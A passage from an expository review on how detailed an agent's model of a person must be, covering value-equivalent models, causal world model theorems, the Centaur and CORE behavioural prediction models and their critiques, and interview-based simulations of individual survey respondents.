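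An agent that can't tell which bits will matter might want to read them all as a precaution. If each of the nine unused bits became the controlling bit in turn under some new condition, the scan would save between five and six drinks in all. The precaution is therefore worthwhile if the scan is cheap and harmless, or if a single mistake under new conditions would be disastrous. For example, if a drug kills some patients at the first dose, learning who is at risk by watching patients take it would mean letting some of them die.

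### Models built for a purpose

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards which actions to take, have to choose what to include in a model because memory and data are limited. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose and needn't reproduce every detail of reality.

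Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Their models consist of the reward r for each action in each state and the probabilities of the next state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and v is any function that gives each state a score. Planning algorithms repeatedly compute

(T v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

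which is the expected reward for the action A that π takes in state s, plus the expected score of the next state S′, discounted by a factor γ below 1. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions can take whichever model is simplest.

As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. If the states are the toy person's 1,024 microstates and the agent has two actions, two independent policies and 1,024 independent functions are enough to rule out every other model. The agent would need as many independent ways of scoring her condition as there are microstates. The remaining model is perfect only for the states the designer listed, so it contains her synapses only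 if the designer included them.

An agent with a fixed goal doesn't need a perfect model just because it considers every possible way of acting. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires a model to be right only about how much total reward each policy would earn. Many models can meet this requirement even when every policy is included, and all of them lead to an optimal policy. They can misdescribe any feature that never affects the reward, such as the background of an image or, for a café, the toy person's nine idle bits.

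*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) gives the example of a squirrel that must cross a field to reach a nut while a hawk flies back and forth at five times the squirrel's speed. A model needs the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. It can leave out the clouds, wind and weather, and Alver and Precup prove that planning with the smaller model loses nothing.

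They also give reasons to leave out irrelevant features even when they are free. When an agent estimates a model from a fixed amount of data, the upper bound on its planning losses rises with the number of feature combinations the model distinguishes. In their experiments, planning with the smaller models was also robust to changes in the environment. These results are consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts, because the theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian and these agents estimate their models from limited samples.

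Lu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to what an agent should find out. Their *learning target*, written χ, is the particular thing that an agent is trying to learn, as opposed to everything about its environment ℰ. A good target takes few bits to learn, and an agent that knows it can earn nearly as much as possible. The measure of success is *regret*, the expected shortfall in total reward over T steps compared with the best possible policy. If the agent never becomes less certain about its target, then

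regret of the agent ≤ √( I[χ; ℰ] × (Γ₀ + Γ₁ + … + Γ_{T−1}) ) + regret of the target policy

I[χ; ℰ] is the number of bits the agent must learn about the environment to know its target. Each Γ is an *information ratio*. In its simplest form, the numerator is the square of the reward the agent expects to give up at that step compared with acting on the target, and the denominator is the number of bits it gains about the target. The ratio is high when the agent gives up a lot of reward and learns little about the target. The last term is the regret that remains after the agent has learned its target, because the target may leave out something useful.

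For an agent serving drinks to the toy person, bit 1 is an ideal target. The agent has only one bit to learn, and the last term is zero because no policy does better than one based on bit 1. If the designer makes the whole microstate the target, the last term is still zero, but the agent has ten bits to learn. If the information ratios stay the same, the first term is √10 (about 3.2) times as large. Synapse strengths presumably vary continuously, and identifying continuous quantities completely would typically take infinitely many bits.

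It can even be worth aiming for less than the best action. Suppose a café has 1,024 drinks, and one unknown drink is the customer's favourite. Identifying it takes 10 bits. If one drink in eight is nearly as good, and the quality of each drink is independent of the others, then identifying the first good-enough drink on the menu takes at most about 4.4 bits, however long the menu is, according to a bound that Lu and colleagues use. In exchange, the agent accepts a small loss on every drink it serves. This fails if the customer likes only one drink and dislikes all the others equally, because the agent then has to keep trying drinks until it finds the right one.

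### What stays fixed when a policy changes

So far, an agent's reward has determined how much detail it needs in its model of a person. But even an agent with a modest goal may need to know why a person acts as she does if it plans to change her circumstances. Economists have long argued over how much knowledge of those reasons is necessary.

Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that how much detail a model needs depends on which changes the decision maker is considering, and that knowing certain combinations of the model's parameters is often enough. Suppose a customer buys 24 − 2p coffees a month at a price of p dollars, so she buys 18 at $3 and 16 at $4. The city plans to add a $1 tax to the $4 coffee. If she treats the tax like any other price rise, she will buy 14.

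The 2 in this formula might be the product of two quantities, how much each extra dollar bothers her and how many coffees she gives up per unit of bother. These could be 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. We can't tell which from her purchases, but the forecast for the tax is the same either way. The difference matters if the café moves the price into a monthly subscription and each dollar then bothers her by only half a unit. The 2 becomes 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

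In 1976, Robert Lucas made a more damaging criticism of forecasts based on past behaviour. He argued that a relation between, say, inflation and unemployment may break down once a government tries to exploit it, because people come to expect the policy and change their decisions. The same can happen in a café whose records show that the customer buys two coffees instead of one on surprise half-price days. If the café announces half-price coffee every Friday, she may start skipping her coffee on Thursdays, and the café could not predict this from its records.

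Lucas's followers responded by modelling people's tastes, constraints and expectations, hoping that at least the tastes would stay the same under the new policy. This takes the model below behaviour to cognitive mechanisms. Tastes can also change, and modelling neurons wouldn't remove the problem, because synapses change every time a person learns something. The laws of physics stay fixed, but using them to forecast an order would require the whole microstate. A forecaster needs something that stays the same under the particular changes being considered, and it can be found at any level.

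### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with enough different changes must have learned a causal model. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The changes are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable without regard to the others, such as by setting the temperature to "hot" or reversing a yes-or-no answer.

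Suppose an agent chooses the best action under every such mixture. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects its reward, directly or indirectly. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good actions after any such change.

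The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent switches its offer. Suppose an experimenter wants to work out how likely the café customer is to want coffee in hot weather, using only the agent's offers. The experimenter tells the agent that with probability m the day will be hot, and that otherwise something will make the customer certain to want coffee. If the chance that she wants coffee on a hot day is q, her total chance of wanting it is mq + (1 − m), and a competent agent switches from coffee to tea when this falls below one half. If it switches at m = 5/6, then q must be 0.4, which matches the café's records of 20 coffees on 50 hot days. Repeating this for other variables recovers the rest of the model.

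Their main example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment she hasn't seen used before. To judge the patients' risks well without experimenting on them, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in the environment and know which change has occurred. Its decision must affect its reward but not the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover a café whose service changes what the customer wants tomorrow, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The best action must depend on the environment, since otherwise there is nothing to learn. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the rewards but not their average. The agent has "learned"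 the model only in the sense that its choices contain the same information as the model.

A follow-up covers agents whose actions do change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to recover from its choices the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error no greater than

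√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The method offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals. In one version of the café, the agent can bet either that the customer will finish at most k of the next 100 decaffeinated coffees or that she will finish more than k. If it switches sides at around k = 70, it is acting as if she finishes each cup with probability about 0.7. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

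These theorems are narrower than the claim sometimes drawn from them, that a sufficiently capable agent must end up with a complete model of everything. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model, and an agent that is imperfect or plans only so far ahead may never learn about rare events. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which nobody can do with a living brain. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. But no theorem of this kind could show that an agent must learn the toy person's nine idle bits if its goals concern only her choices, which those bits never affect.

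How detailed an agent's model of a customer must be depends on which interventions the agent has to cope with. If these are new prices and hotter weather, the model's variables can be ones like thirst and taste. If they include arbitrary changes to any synapse that affects the customer's orders, Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to the synapses too, and the model comes close to mechanistic completeness for the parts of the brain involved. Almost no task exposes an agent to such changes.

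One of their assumptions is that the list of variables includes every common cause. Brain states surely affect both a customer's thirst and her mood, but a coarse variable such as tiredness can stand in for the neural detail if that detail affects thirst and mood only through tiredness. This condition is much like the informational closure of Rosas and colleagues, and whether it holds for people has to be tested.

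An agent that faces changed environments needs deeper knowledge than one that only faces new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that to pursue any goal under the usual conditions, an agent needs to know how the state changes over time, but not which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. In the café example, it may be enough to know that thirst and bad temper tend to occur together. But if a new drug suppresses thirst, the agent has to know whether thirst causes the bad temper or the other way round.

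### Goals that do pay for neural detail

| Goal | Detail it rewards | When more detail stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Serve a person in familiar conditions | Behavioural traces | When no further fact would change the service |
| Act well when prices, rules or offers change | Tastes, expectations and other cognitive mechanisms | When the model covers the changes the agent may face |
| Treat a diseased brain | The neural structures involved in the disease and its treatment | When the best treatment is clear |
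| Copy a particular person | Whatever the copy must share with the original | At a level that nobody has established |
| Learn as many bits as possible about a brain | The neural microstate | Only when the description is complete |

Doctors already use neural detail to choose treatments. Parkinson's disease and essential tremor can cause similar tremors, but Parkinson's destroys cells that produce the chemical messenger dopamine, while essential tremor mostly spares them. Levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, often helps patients with Parkinson's but rarely those with essential tremor. When a doctor can't settle the diagnosis by watching a patient's hands, a scan of the dopamine system can change the prescription. Similarly, a surgeon who plans to remove the tissue where a patient's seizures begin needs to know where it is, and a diary of the seizures doesn't show the location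 precisely enough.

In both cases the doctor needs a few particular facts about the brain and can ignore most of the microstate. The patient must also survive, so a scan that destroys the brain can't help treat that patient, though it might help treat later ones.

Copying a particular person is the goal that comes closest to requiring mechanistic completeness, but how close depends on what counts as a copy. If the copy only has to convince her friends in conversation, it needs predictive sufficiency over a very wide range of conditions, and records of what she has said and done may provide much of the necessary information. If it must also have memories that she never mentioned and that never affected anything she did, only her brain could supply them, because those records would not contain them. For someone who believes that a copy must share her physical organisation to be her at all,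 neural detail is part of the goal, and predicting her behaviour cannot replace it, however accurate the predictions are.

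## Experiments on predicting choices at scale

An agent with an everyday goal needs only records of people's behaviour, or at most a model of their tastes and expectations. Experiments can test whether such models predict people well enough to be useful. Psychologists and economists have recorded millions of choices, mostly in short laboratory tasks, and have built models from them without using brain data.

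### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

An error rate, like an accuracy score, means little without the noise ceiling for comparison. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a theory with the best that anyone could do using the same information:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

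The naive rule is a simple guess, such as picking an option at random. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible rule using the same features, which are the recorded facts about each case. A theory scores 0% if it does no better than the naive rule and 100% if it predicts as well as the best possible rule.

This measure is purely predictive, although its name is easy to confuse with mechanistic completeness. A theory can score 100% without describing any mechanism, let alone a neural microstate.

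In the café, always guessing "coffee" gives the wrong answer on 20% of days, and the best rule that uses the thermometer is wrong on 15%. A theory that is wrong on 16% of days scores (20 − 16)/(20 − 15), or 80%. Suppose adding a brain scanner could cut the lowest achievable error to 5%. The same theory, making the same forecasts, would now score (20 − 16)/(20 − 5), or about 27%. A high score means that a theory captures nearly all the predictive value of the features it was given, but it doesn't measure how much other features would add.

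Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each distinct combination of features, the table stores the prediction that works best on one part of the data. They then test the table on the rest. This method works only when the data contain many observations of each combination.

One dataset used by Fudenberg and colleagues records how much people think various lotteries are worth. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and weigh probabilities unevenly, scores 95% on it. The lookup table predicts only slightly better, even though the theory's mean squared error of 67.38 may seem high. In another task, people make up sequences that are supposed to look random, and the best theory the researchers tried scores only 24%. The features there are strings of seven binary digits, so the table needs no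 more than 128 entries, yet it reduces the error about four times as much as the theory. Psychologists could therefore predict these sequences much better without measuring anything new.

The 95% score is for predicting an average valuation, because the features describe the lottery and not the person, so disagreement between people counts as noise. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other settings in which economic models are nearly complete. In one of them, the predicted quantity is also an average, the rate of cooperation in repeated games.

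A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a theory fits artificial data that it should fit poorly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that the original score uses only the best-fitting version of a theory, and proposes a variant that lowers a theory's score if many of its other versions predict badly.

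### A language model trained on ten million choices

A lookup table cannot predict choices in an experiment that nobody has run. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model that could predict choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into English, turning each participant's session into a text containing the instructions, what the participant saw, which button they pressed and what happened next. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Its experiments include gambling, memory and category-learning tasks.

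They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, by training it further on the new texts. They left its original parameters unchanged and added a small set of adjustable ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. The training objective counted only the model's predictions of the participants' responses, not of the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single processor. They called the resulting model Centaur.

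The usual score for such models is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all choices. For each choice, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better, and the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A model that gives even odds on every two-way choice scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
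|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice that one of these participants made, compared with 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the experiments.

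The other three tests used experiments that were not in the training data. One was based on the *two-step task*, in which a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that changes slowly over the game. Psych-101 includes the task with spaceships, and the test replaced them with magic carpets. The slot-machine test made a slightly bigger change, but Psych-101 already contained games with two options and games with more than three, so a three-option game falls between them.

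Logical reasoning was the most demanding test because Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded all such experiments from Psych-101. Fine-tuning still helped, but Centaur typically assigned people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%, which is too low to be of much use for forecasting.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole games by feeding its own choices back in as if a participant had made them. In a slot-machine game it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task it reproduced the spread of human strategies. Some players repeat whatever was rewarded, which is called model-free learning. Others are model-based, meaning they take into account which ship usually goes where, so they switch ships if a rare flight leads to treasure. Many people mix the two strategies.

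### Whether Centaur uses the task

*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025), a news report for *Science*, describes several cognitive scientists who doubted that Centaur mimics human thought or that its results would generalise. Part of the dispute is about what Centaur bases its predictions on. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row may well press it again whatever the task is, so a model could score well by continuing patterns in the button presses.

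Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this on four experiments. They removed task information from the text, in one condition leaving little except the participant's past choices, and found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version had no instructions, one kept only the choices, and one replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They acknowledge that it always did best with the original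 text, so it must have been using some of what they removed.

The order to press J is a poor test of forecasting, though. In the transcript that follows it, the participant presses other buttons, so anyone predicting the next press should infer that the order has no effect. Using past choices is legitimate, since they can carry real information about what someone will do next. The criticism matters more when the instructions change. A café that wants to know how customers will respond to a new counter sign needs a model whose forecasts depend on the sign's content.

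Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the problem more systematically. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 in much the same way, and tested eight of them on 27 experiments while removing more and more of the text. They measured how much predictive information was left:

retention = (chance score − score on the altered text) / (chance score − score on the full text)

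The chance score is ln k for a choice among k options, so a retention of 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

| What the models could read | Average retention |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with the content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

Masking replaces the details of each trial with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" but keeps the trial's layout. It accounts for 75.7% of the total loss between the first row and the last, which Oh and Gobet describe as destroying 75.7% of the learned information. The instructions account for 12.5%, which fits Liu and Ding's finding that Centaur does fairly well without them. Xie and Zhu's result also held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but past choices alone were not enough across the 27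 experiments.

The negative numbers should be interpreted with some caution, because a forecaster that merely lacked information could predict even odds and get zero. These models did worse, presumably because they had never seen masked texts in training and kept making confident guesses. The experiment therefore shows that the models normally use what the participant saw and was told, but a model trained only on past choices might predict much better from them.

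Average scores can also hide why a model's predictions are right, a problem for which Oh and Gobet cite Bowers and colleagues (2025). They cite Namazova and colleagues (2025) in connection with a narrower worry, that a model might use the stimuli but also be influenced by the order of the trials when that order is irrelevant. Oh and Gobet tested this by shuffling the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, and where order carries no information. It did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer of money depends on the previous answer. The test covers only two experiments, but most of Psych-101 can't be used for it because the order of trials usually matters.

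### How small a sufficient model can be

Oh and Gobet also found that 70 billion parameters are far more than the familiar experiments require. When fine-tuning could adjust enough of the model, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. When it could adjust less, matching Centaur took between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning improved the scores of the eight models they compared most closely by an average of 0.188 nats, while going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved scores by only 0.019 nats.

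After fine-tuning, these eight models' scores on new participants were all within 0.028 nats of each other. More data of the same kind didn't help much either. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of sessions, their largest model improved by less than the time before, and the last doubling improved it by only 0.008 nats.

One would expect this pattern near the noise ceiling, but it isn't proof that the models are near it, because they all shared a training method that may have its own limit. Any such ceiling would also apply only to the information in the transcripts. None of these experiments compared a behavioural record with the same record plus a brain scan, so they don't show what the scan would have added.

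Even a model at the ceiling may not be sufficient for a given task. For example, a typical probability of 64% is probably too low for brewing drinks in advance.

### Prediction and mechanism

Besides using Centaur to predict choices, Binz and colleagues describe it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They offer brain data as evidence that fine-tuning made its internal workings more like those of humans. The data came from 94 people who played the two-step task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a formula to predict brain activity from Centaur's internal activity. These predictions were consistently better than those based on the original Llama, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data.

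A second dataset, from five people reading sentences, gave much weaker support. Fine-tuning improved the correlation by 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and the gain was not significant in any single layer of the network.

Da Pelo and colleagues, who argue that matching behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism, ran two experiments on the two-step task. In the first, they gave five general-purpose language models, without fine-tuning on Psych-101, an example of the game's reward schedule. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 nats, compared with Centaur's published score of 0.51 and the specialised cognitive model's 0.61. Da Pelo and colleagues take this to show that a good behavioural fit is fairly easy to achieve.

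A control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues weakens their case. The models could see from the schedule which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no participant could know before choosing. When the researchers withheld this information from two of the models, the scores rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. They also had to estimate the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against treating the two sets of scores as strictly comparable.

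In the second experiment, three language models were asked to generate plausible activity levels for 14 brain regions at each step of the game, after seeing one example. Their answers correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93, though the absolute levels were far off. Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37, on a different and harder measure. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the high correlations may just mean the models copied the example's general profile, in which some regions are always more active than others. This is a valid concern about correlations across regions, but it applies less to Centaur, because a fixed profile wouldn't help in a test that treats each region separately.

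Da Pelo and colleagues have a stronger objection to another of Centaur's results. People take longer to choose when they are more uncertain, and Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's uncertainty accounts for response times better than that of rival models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities Centaur learned by imitating choices. A model that got those probabilities right would predict response times too, whatever mechanism it used.

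*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and says that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior" without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. The lack of mechanisms matters for a theory of the mind, but not for predicting which button a participant will press.

Still, Centaur can help researchers look for mechanisms. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. As a formal model, this rule had a misfit score of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

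Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule, which takes a weighted average of the two considerations, scored 71.7. It fits in one sentence and predicts these choices as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. They developed and scored it on the same experiment, so it still needs testing on new participants.

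### CORE, a model built from memories

The revised rule covers one experiment. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) asked whether a few well-known principles of memory and learning could cover well over a hundred experiments. Their model, CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding"), has 452,608 parameters, roughly 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. It reads the transcript of a session as a string of speech sounds and predicts the next button press.

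CORE's memory is a grid of numbers that links cues to contents, and it starts each session empty. At every step the model calculates a cue from what it is currently reading, lets its old memories fade a little, and looks up what the faded memory predicts for that cue. It then stores only the part that it failed to predict:

prediction error = current input − what the faded memory returns for the current cue

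new memory = faded old memory + learning rate × prediction error × cue

In a one-number version of the model, suppose the memory for a slot machine is 4 points, the forgetting factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the machine pays 8 points, the old memory fades to 3.6, the prediction error is 4.4, and the new memory is 3.6 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 5.8.

CORE recalls something by comparing a query with all the stored cues and adding up their contents, giving more weight to closer matches. The rates of learning and forgetting depend on the current input, so the model can keep its memories during one game and drop them when the next begins. It stacks six of these memories, each passing its output to the one above. The model describes cognitive mechanisms and has no terms for neurons, though Binz and Schulz mention proposals for how neurons might implement such a memory.

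CORE was trained on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. On 597,873 choices from sessions excluded from training, it scored about 0.44 nats per choice, where lower is better. A Transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, scored 0.55 with the same number of layers and the same training data, and CORE did better in all 62 studies from which the experiments came. Centaur scored 0.65, and CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies.

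The comparison with Centaur favors CORE. CORE was trained on thousands of sessions from the same experiments in the same wording, whereas Centaur was fine-tuned on Psych-101, and Binz and Schulz don't report refitting it to these data. The transcripts were also new and written by other AI models, so Centaur's poor score may reflect unfamiliar text as much as any weakness in its design. A fairer comparison would use one of Oh and Gobet's small models, fine-tuned on the same transcripts. Binz and Schulz both worked on Centaur too, so their preprint is not an independent assessment of either model. They also trained CORE from only one random starting point.

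The Transformer is the better baseline, although its input was text split into chunks of letters, while CORE's was speech sounds. When Binz and Schulz gave CORE the same chunks, it still outperformed the Transformer by about 0.10 nats per choice, so something about the memory rules seems to help.

It is less clear which of the psychological principles account for the model's accuracy. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a model with versions that lack particular components. Binz and Schulz did this and found that using one layer of memory instead of six worsened predictions by 0.165 nats per choice, but stacked layers are a feature of almost every modern neural network. Removing forgetting worsened predictions by 0.023, and storing the raw input instead of the prediction error worsened them by only 0.007, although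 learning from prediction errors is among the best-established ideas in psychology.

Next, they ran CORE as a participant in the experiments, and its choices reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original studies had reported.

| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced | An effect that CORE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 | People choose better when they also see what the other option would have paid |
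| Risky and delayed rewards | 9 of 13 | People take fewer risks in a context that makes them averse to losses |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | Intuitive instructions lead to more planning in the two-step task |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | Practising one rule at a time reduces confusion between rules |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | The wording of a moral dilemma changes people's answers |

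Six of the 17 failures went in the right direction but weren't statistically significant, and some of those effects are fragile in people too. The others occurred because CORE has no mechanism for planning ahead or because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments and lacks the knowledge of language and the world that participants bring with them. With a single layer of memory it reproduced only 22 effects, and without forgetting it reproduced 42. Forgetting therefore matters more for the pattern of behaviour than its small effect on the prediction score suggests.

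Some of CORE's internal quantities also change in ways that psychologists would expect. In one part of the network, the learning rate fell as a game went on in 15 of 17 experiments, much as an ideal learner relies less on each new result as results accumulate. In another part, memories faded far more quickly at the boundary between games. Binz and Schulz picked these parts because they showed the effects most strongly, but most of the same layer behaved similarly.

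This makes it plausible, though far from certain, that people's choices in these tasks depend on something like CORE's memory. Binz and Schulz say that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not, because it learned from data how to calculate its cues and its rates of learning and forgetting.

### Familiar experiments and new ones

CORE's results provide little evidence about new conditions. Binz and Schulz held back sessions rather than whole experiments, so the training data included other people doing every task the model was tested on. The 67 effects likewise came from experiments in the training data.

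Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 new experiments from Psych-201. The eight models ranged from about 0.79 to 1.03 nats, a spread of 0.244, compared with 0.028 on Psych-101. Larger models did better, with no sign of a ceiling. Making a model ten times larger improved its predictions by 0.104 to 0.172 nats on new experiments, compared with 0.014 to 0.026 on familiar ones.

Fine-tuning was also much less reliable on the new experiments. On Psych-101, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without this training, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but only three did on the new experiments. Most of the models had learned a good deal about the 160 experiments from ten million choices, but too little about human behavior in general to make up for their smaller size.

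Anyone choosing a model by its scores on the familiar experiments would therefore have picked the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which is nearly as accurate on them and takes less compute to run, and would have discovered its serious weakness only when the task changed. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to expect this kind of failure, because an agent that copes with every change in its environment must have learned the causes that matter, and predicting familiar tasks doesn't require that.

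These failures are not evidence that the models needed neural data. The larger models did better than the smaller ones with no more information about brains, presumably because of the general knowledge they had learned from ordinary text. Oh and Gobet think a wider range of experiments would help more than extra participants in the old ones. Binz and Schulz list planning, background knowledge and a long-term memory among the things CORE lacks, all of which belong to the level of cognitive mechanisms.

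They can't yet add the long-term memory, because a typical experiment in their data lasts less than an hour. A more important gap for modelling a particular person is that Psych-101 and Psych-201 don't follow anyone from one experiment to another. The datasets therefore can't show whether a model given half an hour of a woman's slot-machine choices could predict what she would do in a moral dilemma.

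## Simulating particular people from interviews and surveys

A café that knows nothing about a new customer can do fairly well by offering her its most popular drink. Predicting how she differs from other customers is harder and requires information about her. Researchers have tested how much such information improves predictions by collecting hours of answers from each of a thousand or more people, giving the answers to a language model, and asking it to answer other questions as each person would.

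### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, and each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of American lives. It first asked for the person's life story, then covered topics such as family, work and politics, making up follow-up questions along the way. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

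They then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a person, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Other simulations used five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party) or the person's other survey answers. The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o, and the revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The results below cover the 150 GSS questions left after the researchers removed 27 that were close to questions in the interview.

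| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic facts hardly improve on guessing the most common answer, but the interview adds another nine points. Some of this gain is retrieval, since a typical transcript states the answers to about 10% of the questions and implies another 31%. For example, a participant who has been on disability for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. But the interview simulation also beat the demographic one by five points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied.

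Much of the interview was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The sample includes only people who came back two weeks later. For 415 people who did the interview but didn't return, the simulation with interviews and surveys was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who returned, though its advantage over demographics was about the same. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

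### Dividing by a person's own consistency

Participants changed about one answer in five over the two weeks. To allow for this, Park and colleagues planned to divide each simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. For the interview simulation this gives

69.4 / 79.5 = 87%

Averaging the individual participants' ratios gives 88%. The 2024 version reported 85% with GPT-4o, and the revision reports 83% with GPT-4o on the remaining 150 questions.

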